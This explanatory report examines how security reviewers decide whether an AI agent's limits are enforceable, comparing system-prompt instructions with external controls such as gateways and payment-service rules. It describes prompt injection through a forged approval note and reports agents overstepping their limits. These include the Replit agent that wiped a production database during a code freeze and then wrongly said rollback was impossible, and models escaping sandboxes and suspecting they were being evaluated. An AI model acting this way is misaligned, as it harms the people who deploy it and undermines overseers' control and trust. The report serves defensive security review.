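# How security reviews judge whether an AI agent's limits are enforceable

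## What a security review of an AI agent examines

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human input at each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices and write software. Security reviewers work out what an agent can reach and change, then look for whatever would stop it from going further. Much of the guidance behind these reviews dates from 2026, and its terminology still varies. US federal documents since that autumn use "SI agent", where SI stands for "super intelligence", because a September executive order requires the term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

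AI agents get their own security review because they behave differently from the employees and conventional software that companies already know how to check. An employee who meets something unusual can stop and ask, and conventional payment software stops when an input falls outside its rules, but an agent may do neither. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can continue its work. The payment system may accept both the vendor and the amount, even though nobody authorized the agent to sign a contract.

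### The parts of an agent

An online retailer might use a customer-service agent to read orders and issue refunds, but want a person to approve any refund above $200. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work.

The model at the centre of the agent only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. The system prompt is the deployer's standing text instructions to the model, which it receives before any user input. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The refund agent's tools are two functions, one that looks up an order and one that pays money back. Its credentials are the keys or tokens that identify it to the order database and the payment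 service. The execution environment is the machine or container in which all this runs, with the files and network connections available there.

Suppliers use the word "harness" differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses it for the model's instructions and guardrails, including an instruction never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. OpenAI uses it for the software layer, and warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. A reviewer who is told that "the harness requires confirmation" therefore has to find out whether the requirement is an instruction to the model or a check in code. The rest of this report uses "harness" to mean the software layer.

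Testing only the model can lead reviewers to misjudge the agent. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites coding tests in which an older model, GPT-3.5, improved from 48.1% to 95.1% when developers ran it in a loop that let it revise its work, beating the stronger GPT-4 answering in one attempt. This result concerns capability and provides little direct evidence about security, but it shows that what an agent can do depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. On security, Anthropic argues that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

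### One refund, from message to payment

When a customer writes to ask for a refund on a $140 kettle that arrived broken, a filter may inspect the message and block it before the model receives it. Such filters are usually classifiers, which are models trained to recognise attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes them in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a way to reduce attackers' success rates, but advises against relying on detection alone.

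If the message passes, the harness sends it to the model with the system prompt and a description of the two tools. The model returns a tool call that names the lookup function and the order number. The harness can reject the call if it is malformed, apply a setting that blocks the tool, or hold the call until a person approves it. The order database can also reject the call, for instance when the order belongs to someone other than the customer in the conversation. If neither blocks the call, the harness passes the order details back to the model, which returns a second tool call for a $140 refund.

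Some deployers place a gateway between the agent and its tools, which is software that every tool call has to pass through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one that checks each request against the deployer's policies before allowing access to the tool, and logs every decision. According to AWS's walkthrough of the product, the gateway works from an identity token and the tool call itself. A persuasive story told to the agent is not part of that input, so it is unlikely to change the gateway's decision. For the same reason, the gateway cannot be used to check whether a $140 refund is deserved. It also governs only the calls that go through it, so a reviewer will look for other routes, such as a payment key that the agent can use directly.

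Three more controls can stop the refund before any money moves. A credential service can decline to issue the token the refund requires. Network rules in the execution environment can block connections to every address except the few the agent needs. The payment service can run its own check of the caller and the amount, and return an error instead of paying. The harness then passes the result to the model, which writes the customer a reply.

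That makes seven places where software other than the decision-making model could block an action: the filter, the harness, the order database, the gateway, the credential service, the network and the payment service. A given deployment may have only one or two of them working. The timing of a check also matters. Joint guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gives the example of a support agent that checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component uses the agent to call account functions that should need a fresh check each time, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

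### One limit in two forms

The retailer can put its $200 limit in the system prompt ("Never issue a refund of more than $200") or make it a rule in the payment service, which then rejects any larger request made under the agent's identity. An outside observer cannot tell the two apart during normal operation.

An agent's behaviour departs from its instructions when the model makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. Prompt injection is text in a user message, document or tool result that makes the model follow someone other than its deployer or user. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, in which the agent retrieves it. For a retailer's refund agent, the indirect form might be a delivery note, stored with the order, that says a manager has already approved $900. The lookup tool returns the note with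 the rest of the order, and the model has no dependable way to tell the retailer's instructions from a stranger's text. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, conclude in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

In security and audit, a control is any measure a company relies on to keep a risk within bounds. An external control is a check or restriction applied by software, infrastructure or people outside the model. An advisory control makes a bad action less likely but cannot by itself stop it. An enforceable boundary is a limit that still holds when the model is mistaken, manipulated or ignores its instructions. An external control can still be only advisory, such as a filter that flags suspicious messages but lets them through.

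Least privilege means giving an identity only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The joint guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person who asked. The refund agent also violates it if its credential gives access to every customer's orders.

Auditors also assess a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if run as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it did work throughout a period. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* illustrates a design problem with a refund limit written in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The stated requirement allows refunds of $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. This error costs the company nothing because the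 rule is too strict, but anyone who read only the requirement would miss it. Assessing operating effectiveness requires evidence over time. If an engineer switches off the retailer's $200 rule for a busy weekend and restores it on Monday, the control has failed for two days even though its design hasn't changed.

### Three measures of exposure

OpenAI proposes three measures for assessing an agent deployment. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent, including the data it can read, the systems it can use, what it can do in them and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

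The refund agent's reachable surface includes every order its credential gives it access to, the refund function, and the chat window through which it could disclose what it has read. Its blast radius depends on how the $200 limit is imposed. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, a single refund can be as large as the payment service allows, because blast radius counts only enforced controls. If the payment service enforces the limit, no single refund can exceed $200, but the number of refunds is still unrestricted, and a hundred of them could total $20,000. If the payment service also freezes the agent's account after ten refunds until a supervisor has reviewed it, the agent can refund at most $2,000 without a second decision, which is the maximum completed effect in money.

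OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it is sent. This approval step controls which replies go out, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of sensitive records and does not cover other ways the data could leave. OpenAI attaches no scale to the three measures, so they are better suited to comparing two deployments than to scoring one.

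### When a provider runs the harness

Where the deployer can block an agent's action depends on whose computers the agent runs on. In what OpenAI calls an enterprise-managed agent, the deployer operates the runtime and manages the credentials and access controls, while the provider runs the model and processes the data the deployer sends. A retailer with this setup could inspect or change nearly every step of a refund except what happens inside the model.

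The provider of a platform-managed agent operates the harness and often takes on responsibility for securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate. The deployer still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it may use, what authority it has and when a person must approve. If the platform stores credentials, it must protect them and enforce the limits on their access, while the deployer must configure that access and check that it is no wider than intended. In a mixed arrangement, a connector that the retailer runs inside its own network remains the retailer's responsibility even when a remote agent sends the request.

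A deployer may be able to block some tool calls in a conversation but not others. When the model calls a tool that the deployer wrote, the deployer's code receives the request and can decline to run it. Anthropic's servers run web search and certain other tools, and they normally finish before the deployer's application receives the response. The deployer can leave such a tool switched off, but its code usually can't check each call before it runs.

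In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of its own identity, cloud and data systems. He advises companies to treat the agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim and to rely on logs that the agent cannot write to.

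OpenAI holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome, and Anthropic likewise asks customers to choose tools, data and permissions with care. Both companies sell agent platforms and have a commercial interest in placing this responsibility on customers, though the retailer is probably the only party that could decide which orders its agent may read. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the EU AI Act and Colorado's law on automated decisions assign different duties to developers and deployers, and that well-drafted contracts specify which party bears each duty.

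### Who asks, and what they can see

A deployer may meet four kinds of review.

| Review | Who asks | What they decide | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal pre-launch review | The deployer's security, legal and business leaders | Whether to launch the agent or widen its access | Configuration, credentials and logs on the deployer's side; for a hosted agent, whatever the provider discloses |
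| Vendor assessment | A business that wants to buy the agent or entrust data to it | Whether to sign, and on what terms | Documents and answers from the supplier, plus whatever the contract lets the customer inspect |
| Independent audit or certification | The deployer or supplier, often because customers want assurance | Whether the controls meet a published standard | Systems, staff and records within an agreed scope |
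| Government assessment | A public body, or a supplier that wants to sell to one | Whether a product or deployment meets an official method or policy | What the method requires the supplier to show |

The internal review has the broadest scope and comes first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants teams to decide before deployment who owns the agent and who approves its access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. CyberMaterial adds the questions of who monitors the agent, who reviews incidents and who may shut it down. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs starts with an inventory of agents and goes on to tests with malicious instructions planted in retrieved content. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month Special* (2026) suggests ten questions for in-house lawyers to ask colleagues, including whether the company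 could shut its agents down and whether it has rehearsed an incident.

Such a review can also end in a refusal to launch. The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a strict reader might let the retailer's agent look up orders but remove its refund tool. Reviewers inside an organisation may also lack a clear view of its agents. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) cites survey figures from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, in which only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into what their agents could access and do. The consortium is behind a security standard for agents and has an interest in promoting it.

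A customer sees much less and has to negotiate for more. Security standards, incident reporting and audit rights are routinely negotiated in software contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), and the firm expects these clauses to matter more with agents. It also asks whether harm an agent causes without an attacker is a security incident, a product defect or a limitation of the technology, a question that rarely came up in older contracts. OpenAI advises companies to ask outside suppliers of tools for past security audits and for their threat models, which are analyses of how an attack or failure could unfold.

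An independent firm can assess a product using a government method. In November 2026 FIOR, a British company that sells an agent gateway, announced that the security firm NCC Group had examined 72 claims about the gateway under an NCSC method. According to the company's account in Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the assessors found no unmet claims and one area of doubt. The assessment covers one version of the gateway. It cannot show whether a buyer's own policies are sensible, or whether an agent has a route to the payment system that bypasses the gateway.

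Governments have also shaped reviews, so far through advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the NCSC issued interim advice on agents in August 2026, with formal guidance still to follow. In October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices, which include assessing risk before work starts and using external auditors. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though deployers can apply them.

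If the retailer showed all of these reviewers the same file, they would disagree about what should count as proof that an agent cannot exceed its limits. Suppose the file contains the sentence in the system prompt, with a thousand test conversations in which the model followed it, and the rule in the payment service, with a log of the requests it rejected. Some specialists would give weight only to the rule. Others would give partial credit to the sentence, the model's training and the filters. A third group would apply existing audit standards and law, which they believe already supply the test. A fourth would hire attackers and judge by what they managed to extract.

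## The case that only controls outside the model count

The strictest reviewers would exclude the retailer's sentence and the thousand test conversations from the file. Those conversations show how the model usually behaves, but these reviewers want to know what the agent cannot do. They would keep the rule in the payment service and the log of rejected requests. In effect, they assume that there is no system prompt and that the model will do whatever an attacker wants, then recalculate the blast radius using only the remaining controls.

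### What its supporters argue

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute put the position most bluntly in guidance reported by Help Net Security: "The model is never the control." The guidance appears to be AWS's chapter in an eBook for the SANS Institute's 2026 Cloud Security Exchange. Introducing the chapter in AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse points out that the same prompt can produce a compliant response to one request and break policy on the next, which can happen without an attacker.

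Rittenhouse and Johnson begin with access to data. If a system prompt tells an agent to show each user only the records that user may see, someone will eventually talk the agent into showing more. They would move the restriction into the database query, so that the search runs with the user's own permissions and the model never receives the other records. At the retailer, the lookup tool would return only the logged-in customer's orders. The agent could not reveal a neighbour's address even if a customer persuaded it to try, because it would never have received the address.

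Proponents of this view call default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern in agent security. Under default-deny, software refuses every action that a policy does not explicitly permit. They also want backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent without waiting for a person, because an agent will not stop to reconsider after a warning as an employee might. They warn against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. The retailer's agent has all three, since it reads customers' orders, reads delivery notes that strangers wrote, and sends messages.

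OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion in its August 2026 guide, using a coding agent as an example. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a parser, a component that interprets structured text. A passage in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI comments that "instructions alone are a weak defense". In its design, the repository's policies block the package and the change to the test, and the agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. Egress controls, which restrict where a system can send data, help contain whatever else the agent tries. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but OpenAI counts the design as a success because it keeps the attempt from reaching production and doing damage there.

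The same guide distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. A policy can block an unapproved destination or keep payments within a threshold, whereas a second model that reviews the agent's plans can only raise doubts and recommend escalation. OpenAI says an advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. It also advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for the retailer means in the payment service.

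The definition of a boundary that best fits this position comes from *Building an Auditable Security Layer for Agentic AI* (Ali, Atta and colleagues, 2026), published on Microsoft's community blog. It defines a boundary as a limit that survives even if whatever it restrains is "adversarial, confused, or simply wrong". Ali and his colleagues argue that a policy in the prompt is only "a suggestion", because it sits in the same stream of text that an attacker can influence. They would treat the model as an untrusted proposer and have the software around it verify its proposals. Hazem Ali, the lead author, runs the company Skytells and holds a Microsoft award for outside experts, so the definition is not Microsoft's own. The abstract for a Microsoft-sponsored session at the Cloud Security Exchange, listed in the SANS Institute's programme, makes a related argument. It describes the gap between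 existing controls and the risks of agents as an architectural problem, and urges companies to govern the data agents can reach before they govern what agents generate.

Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the argument, as AWS does with its policy gateway. But the argument rests mostly on how language models process text, which readers can check for themselves.

### Why a prompt cannot enforce a limit

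When the customer with the broken kettle writes in, the harness assembles one text from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the customer's message and, after the lookup, the order record with any delivery note attached. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. Special markers show where the system prompt ends and the customer's message begins. But these markers are tokens too, and they influence the output only because the model learned to respond to them in training.

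The model takes the whole sequence and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again, until the tool call is complete. If *s* stands for the system prompt, *u* for the customer's message, *d* for the retrieved order and *y* for the output so far, the model is calculating

P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*, *y*).

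Everything to the right of the bar affects the result. The retailer's "Never issue a refund of more than $200" is in *s*, and the stranger's "a manager has already approved $900" is in *d*. Training usually makes *s* count for more, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that the call will comply with it, and no separate step checks the finished call against it. A standard model also gives every token a probability above zero, so a call for $900 can be very unlikely but not impossible. Software can remove candidate tokens before one is selected, for example to keep the output in a valid format, but that software is an external control.

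Small probabilities add up over many conversations. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the $200 rule in each conversation, independent of the others, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, since measured failure rates vary widely with the model and the attack. An attacker can also try different wordings until one works, then reuse it.

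Web developers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The attacker types commands in SQL, a database query language, into a form on a website, and the site pastes them into its own query. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

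Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the order whose number is ___", and sends the customer's entry separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so whatever the customer typed remains data. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application, the model may act on it, because there is only ever a "next token" to predict.

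Researchers are working on ways to mark documents as data, to detect attacks, and to train models to give priority to their instructions. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as developers can fix SQL injection. His judgment is about models as they work today. A model that received instructions and data through separate channels, with some guarantee about how it treated each, would weaken his argument.

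He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so a designer should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model could do the worst that its tools allow. If the company cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

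One rule he recommends is that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The rule came out of an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Couriers cannot issue refunds, so an agent that has read a courier's delivery note could not issue one either. To let the agent issue refunds, the retailer would have to strip the notes out of the order record or have a separate component read them. Many agents would have to be redesigned to follow this rule.

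A permission check avoids this problem because, like the gateway, it does not take the persuasive text as input. The payment service compares the $900 refund with the $200 limit and rejects it, whatever the delivery note says. An attacker who wants the $900 needs a different identity, a fault in the service or another route to the money.

This protection is easy to lose by accident. Suppose the retailer's developers add a "manager approved" field to the refund tool, have the model fill it in, and let the payment service waive the limit when the field is set to yes. The check still runs outside the model, but it now depends on a value the model enters, and the forged note can cause the model to enter yes. A reviewer therefore has to ask where each input to a check comes from as well as where the check runs. Here, the approval should come from a record that the manager creates and the agent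 cannot write.

### The reference monitor test

Computer security had a test for this kind of check long before language models. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of their programs might be hostile. Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use something on the computer against what the user may access. He required it to be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

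The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes these requirements almost word for word as control AC-25 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. None of the catalogue's standard baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems includes AC-25, so a system can meet its baseline without a reference monitor. The idea still appears in guidance on agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the Orchideas Framework* maps complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked, onto a broker that all tool calls go through.

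The retailer's two versions of the $200 limit fare very differently against Anderson's requirements.

| Requirement | The sentence in the system prompt | The rule in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The text is normally present at every step, but no step has to compare the refund with it | Runs on every refund request sent to the service; fails if the agent can pay by another route |
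| Tamper-proof | Users may be unable to edit the sentence, but other text can override its effect | Holds if the agent's identity cannot change the rule or the code that applies it |
| Small enough to verify | The sentence is short, but the model that interprets it is far too large to test completely | One comparison is easy to test; the rest of the payment service is much larger |

The system prompt does badly on Anderson's first requirement, that every access go through a decision, even though the harness sends the prompt to the model every time. The model produces a refund call from everything it has received, and the call never has to pass a check against the instruction. In a long conversation, the harness may also shorten or summarise earlier text, so reviewers need to check that the instruction is still present, particularly if the deployer gave it in the conversation and not in the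 system prompt.

The third requirement is the strongest argument against counting the prompt as a control. Its ten-word sentence is harder to analyze than its length suggests, because its effect depends on the billions of numbers that make up the model and on any other text that might accompany it. A reviewer can learn nearly everything about the payment rule's comparison by testing it at $199.99, $200 and $200.01, but no similar set of test conversations would establish what the model does with the sentence.

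The payment rule could still fail Anderson's requirements. The retailer might have a tool that issues gift cards, which would give customers value without triggering the refund rule. An engineer could have left an old version of the payment interface running. If the rule checks the number and ignores the currency, a refund of 200 pounds gets through a limit of 200 dollars. A coding agent with permission to deploy changes to the payment service could rewrite the rule. Few commercial systems would fully meet Anderson's requirements, but a reviewer can use the requirements to decide where to look. Engineers can find and repair each of these faults, whereas they have no comparable place to repair the way a model weighs its instructions.

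### OWASP on system prompts

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. Reviewers who want an authority for rejecting the retailer's sentence often cite its list for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition's entry on system prompts, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, tells developers that a system prompt is not a secret, "nor should it be used as a security control".

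The entry is mainly about leaks. In one example, a bank's chatbot has a system prompt that states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who extracts the prompt learns the limit and can look for ways around it. OWASP considers the real fault to be that the application left authorisation to the model, not that the prompt leaked, since attackers can usually work out a prompt's rules by watching what the chatbot refuses. It says privilege checks must happen in a "deterministic, auditable manner", for which language models are "not (currently)" suited. If parts of a job need different levels of access, OWASP recommends several agents, each with the least privilege its part requires.

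OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August, a day earlier than some press reports. The entry on system prompts is now called LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, and covers any hidden operational context as well as the system prompt, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary of the category by the training company SecureFlag, lists retrieved policy text and tool descriptions among the things developers should assume an attacker can discover. It keeps the advice to enforce authorisation in separate systems that auditors can inspect. Misinformation is now seventh in the list, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows, so a supplier whose paperwork cites "LLM07" for system prompts is using the 2025 numbering.

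OWASP has not softened its position, despite the move from seventh to eighth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is still first. In the new edition, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's "instruction boundary" and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement that security has to be built on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls around it.

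The incident data behind the new edition support this position less than its advice does. If OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, and victims may also fail to recognise injections. But successful attacks could also be fairly rare, and the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. The argument about tokens shows that a prompt can fail, but neither it nor OWASP's list establishes how often prompts fail in deployed systems.

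### The Replit deletion

The best-known example of an agent overriding an instruction involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

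Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts on X and the screenshots he published with them. In these, the agent said it had panicked when a query returned nothing, and told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence about the cause, since a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account the same way it writes anything else. But Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

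The agent could violate the freeze because the freeze existed only as text. The agent was working on the application in development, but it could also reach the production database and run destructive commands there. Lemkin complained that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze. He repeated the instruction, but that only added more tokens to the model's input. The data was saved because an earlier state could be restored, which did not depend on the model's obedience or on its advice about whether recovery would work.

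Masad announced several changes within days. Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, and it promised separate staging environments for testing and a simpler way to restore a project from backup. It also started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit would also make the agent search the company's documentation, a different kind of change that may improve the agent's decisions but cannot block a command.

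Separating the development and production databases would have prevented this deletion, whatever the agent concluded from an empty query, provided the agent had no credential for the production database. Separation would not protect a user whose only copy of some data is in the development database. This single case also doesn't show how often Replit's agent violates a freeze. Nobody knows how many freezes it obeyed that month, since users generally don't report when an agent follows instructions.

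### What instructions still do

The retailer's sentence still has some value. OpenAI acknowledges that instructions can improve an agent's judgment, and that no single layer of control can determine that an action is safe. OWASP accepts that training a model to behave in a certain way can be effective, though not guaranteed to work. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "model conditioning" as one of six places to defend against prompt injection, along with the tool broker and the input filter.

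Even the designs that supporters of this position recommend rely partly on models' judgment. Ali and his co-authors have the software restrict an agent to read-only tools when a session looks suspicious, based partly on warnings from Prompt Shields, a Microsoft service that detects injected instructions. If the detector misses an attack, their sample code leaves the session in its normal state, in which an agent acting for an administrator can still issue refunds. The check on the user's role still holds, but the downgrade to read-only depends on the detector being right, so a strict reviewer could not count it as an enforceable limit. Rittenhouse and Johnson would let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence in them is high, so some estimate of confidence helps decide which actions run without human involvement.

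External rules also leave much undecided, such as whether a customer deserves a refund. An instruction to ask for a photograph of the damage might prevent many refunds for kettles that were never broken. OpenAI's remedy for the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription is to tie the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for new commitments. Someone has to foresee the problem and write that restriction, whereas an instruction such as "do not enter into contracts" can influence what the agent does in situations nobody listed.

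An instruction changes the likelihood of a bad action, while an enforced limit changes how bad the action can be. Both matter for ordinary mistakes, since the expected loss is roughly the number of refunds, times the chance that one goes wrong, times the cost when it does. A retailer that handles 10,000 refunds a month would gain a good deal from wording that halved the error rate. The likelihood is a much poorer guide against a determined attacker, because he picks the inputs and can keep trying. The limit in the payment service may be the only thing protecting the money from him.

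## The case that instructions, training and filters deserve partial credit

The payment service's $200 rule cannot stop a $150 refund for a kettle that never broke. Some reviewers favour defence in depth, which means layering controls so that one failure does not expose the whole system. They would keep the rule and also give the retailer some credit for whatever makes that refund less likely, including the sentence in the system prompt, the model's training, and any filter or second model that checks its work. They accept that all of these can fail, but they want to know how often, and they think a review that counts them as worthless will misjudge the risk of most agents.

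The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies supported this position in joint guidance issued in May 2026. The guidance recommends a clear instruction hierarchy in the prompt, explicit "do-not-do" rules, filters for injected instructions, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. The agencies write that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks, but they warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. They also recommend deny lists and minimal permissions, so a supplier cannot cite the guidance to justify relying on a prompt alone.

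### How each measure works

A prohibition in the system prompt changes the probabilities that the model assigns to its next tokens, and the change can be large. In August 2025 the security company SPLX ran GPT-5 through more than 1,000 attack scenarios, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. With only the prompt changed, the model's security score was 2.4% with no safety instructions and 43.4% with a basic set. SPLX devised the scoring, and 43.4% is still a poor result.

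Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model did worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat service, and left the training fix to later models. Deployers usually can't retrain a model, but they can reword a prompt the day they find a problem.

The evidence is weaker for agents that exceed their limits without an attacker. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* that Anthropic found explicit guardrails cut its models' attempts to leave a sandbox by 68% to 96%. A sandbox is an isolated execution environment that restricts access to files, processes and the network. Even a 96% cut would leave one in 25 of the original attempts. The figures are second-hand, and "guardrails" may cover more than written rules.

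An instruction hierarchy sets which instructions take priority when they conflict. The system prompt usually ranks above the user's messages, and text from documents or tools has no authority to give instructions. Developers train models on many examples of conflicts, such as a refund limit in the system prompt and a contrary note in a retrieved record, and reward outputs that follow the higher-ranking source. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker and using the weaknesses it finds to make later models more robust.

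OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for the retailer because the forged delivery note reaches the model through a tool result.

Training can also change what a model does when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a big improvement in a few months, but Mythos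 5.2 still escaped in more than 50 scenarios. It also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Classifiers work outside the model that makes the decisions. An input classifier scores each message or tool result by how much it resembles an attack, and an output classifier does the same for proposed tool calls or replies. Ordinary software then blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers, such as one who truthfully writes that a manager has already approved her refund. The comparison with the threshold is exact, but the score is a model's estimate. An attack that scores too low isn't blocked and can use all of the agent's authority.

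A reviewing model is a second language model that judges whether a proposed action fits a policy. It can consider things that are hard to express as a fixed rule, such as whether a payment makes sense for the task. Cross writes that in Anthropic's tests, monitors of this general kind blocked 96% to 100% of misaligned actions in offline replays. A replay runs the monitor over recorded cases, so nobody was adapting an attack to get past it.

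The reviewing model can also be manipulated. If the retailer passes it the whole conversation, the forged delivery note may mislead both models. The retailer could give it only the proposed refund, the refund policy and records that outsiders cannot write to, but it would then have less information for judging whether the refund is deserved. Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than it appears to. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes families of attacks that often worked across models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

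### Limits that are hard to write as permissions

The best argument for partial credit is that nobody has managed to express some limits as permissions. OpenAI's invoice agent, for example, tried to renew a document-signing subscription. If the agent were allowed to pay vendors on an approved list, up to $1,000 at a time, from one account, a $400 renewal with one of those vendors would pass every check in the payment service and commit the company to a contract it never authorised.

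Even if nobody anticipated subscriptions, a system prompt that forbids new contracts may still stop the agent from starting one, and a reviewing model that sees both the payment and the agent's task may flag that they don't match.

Stricter reviewers reply that the company chose its permissions badly. In the design OpenAI recommends, each request creates a task with its own token, which can record who requested the work and what it may include. The agent exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that work for a particular resource and action. If the task is to pay invoice 4471, the payment service can require an approved invoice with that number and a matching amount. The renewal has no such invoice, so the service rejects it. The agent then needs separate approval from someone authorized to make the commitment.

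This catches the renewal without relying on the agent's judgment, as long as the agent cannot mark invoices as approved itself. The company also has to decide what an approved invoice permits, because a clerk who approves the bill for a one-year subscription may not notice a clause that renews it for three years.

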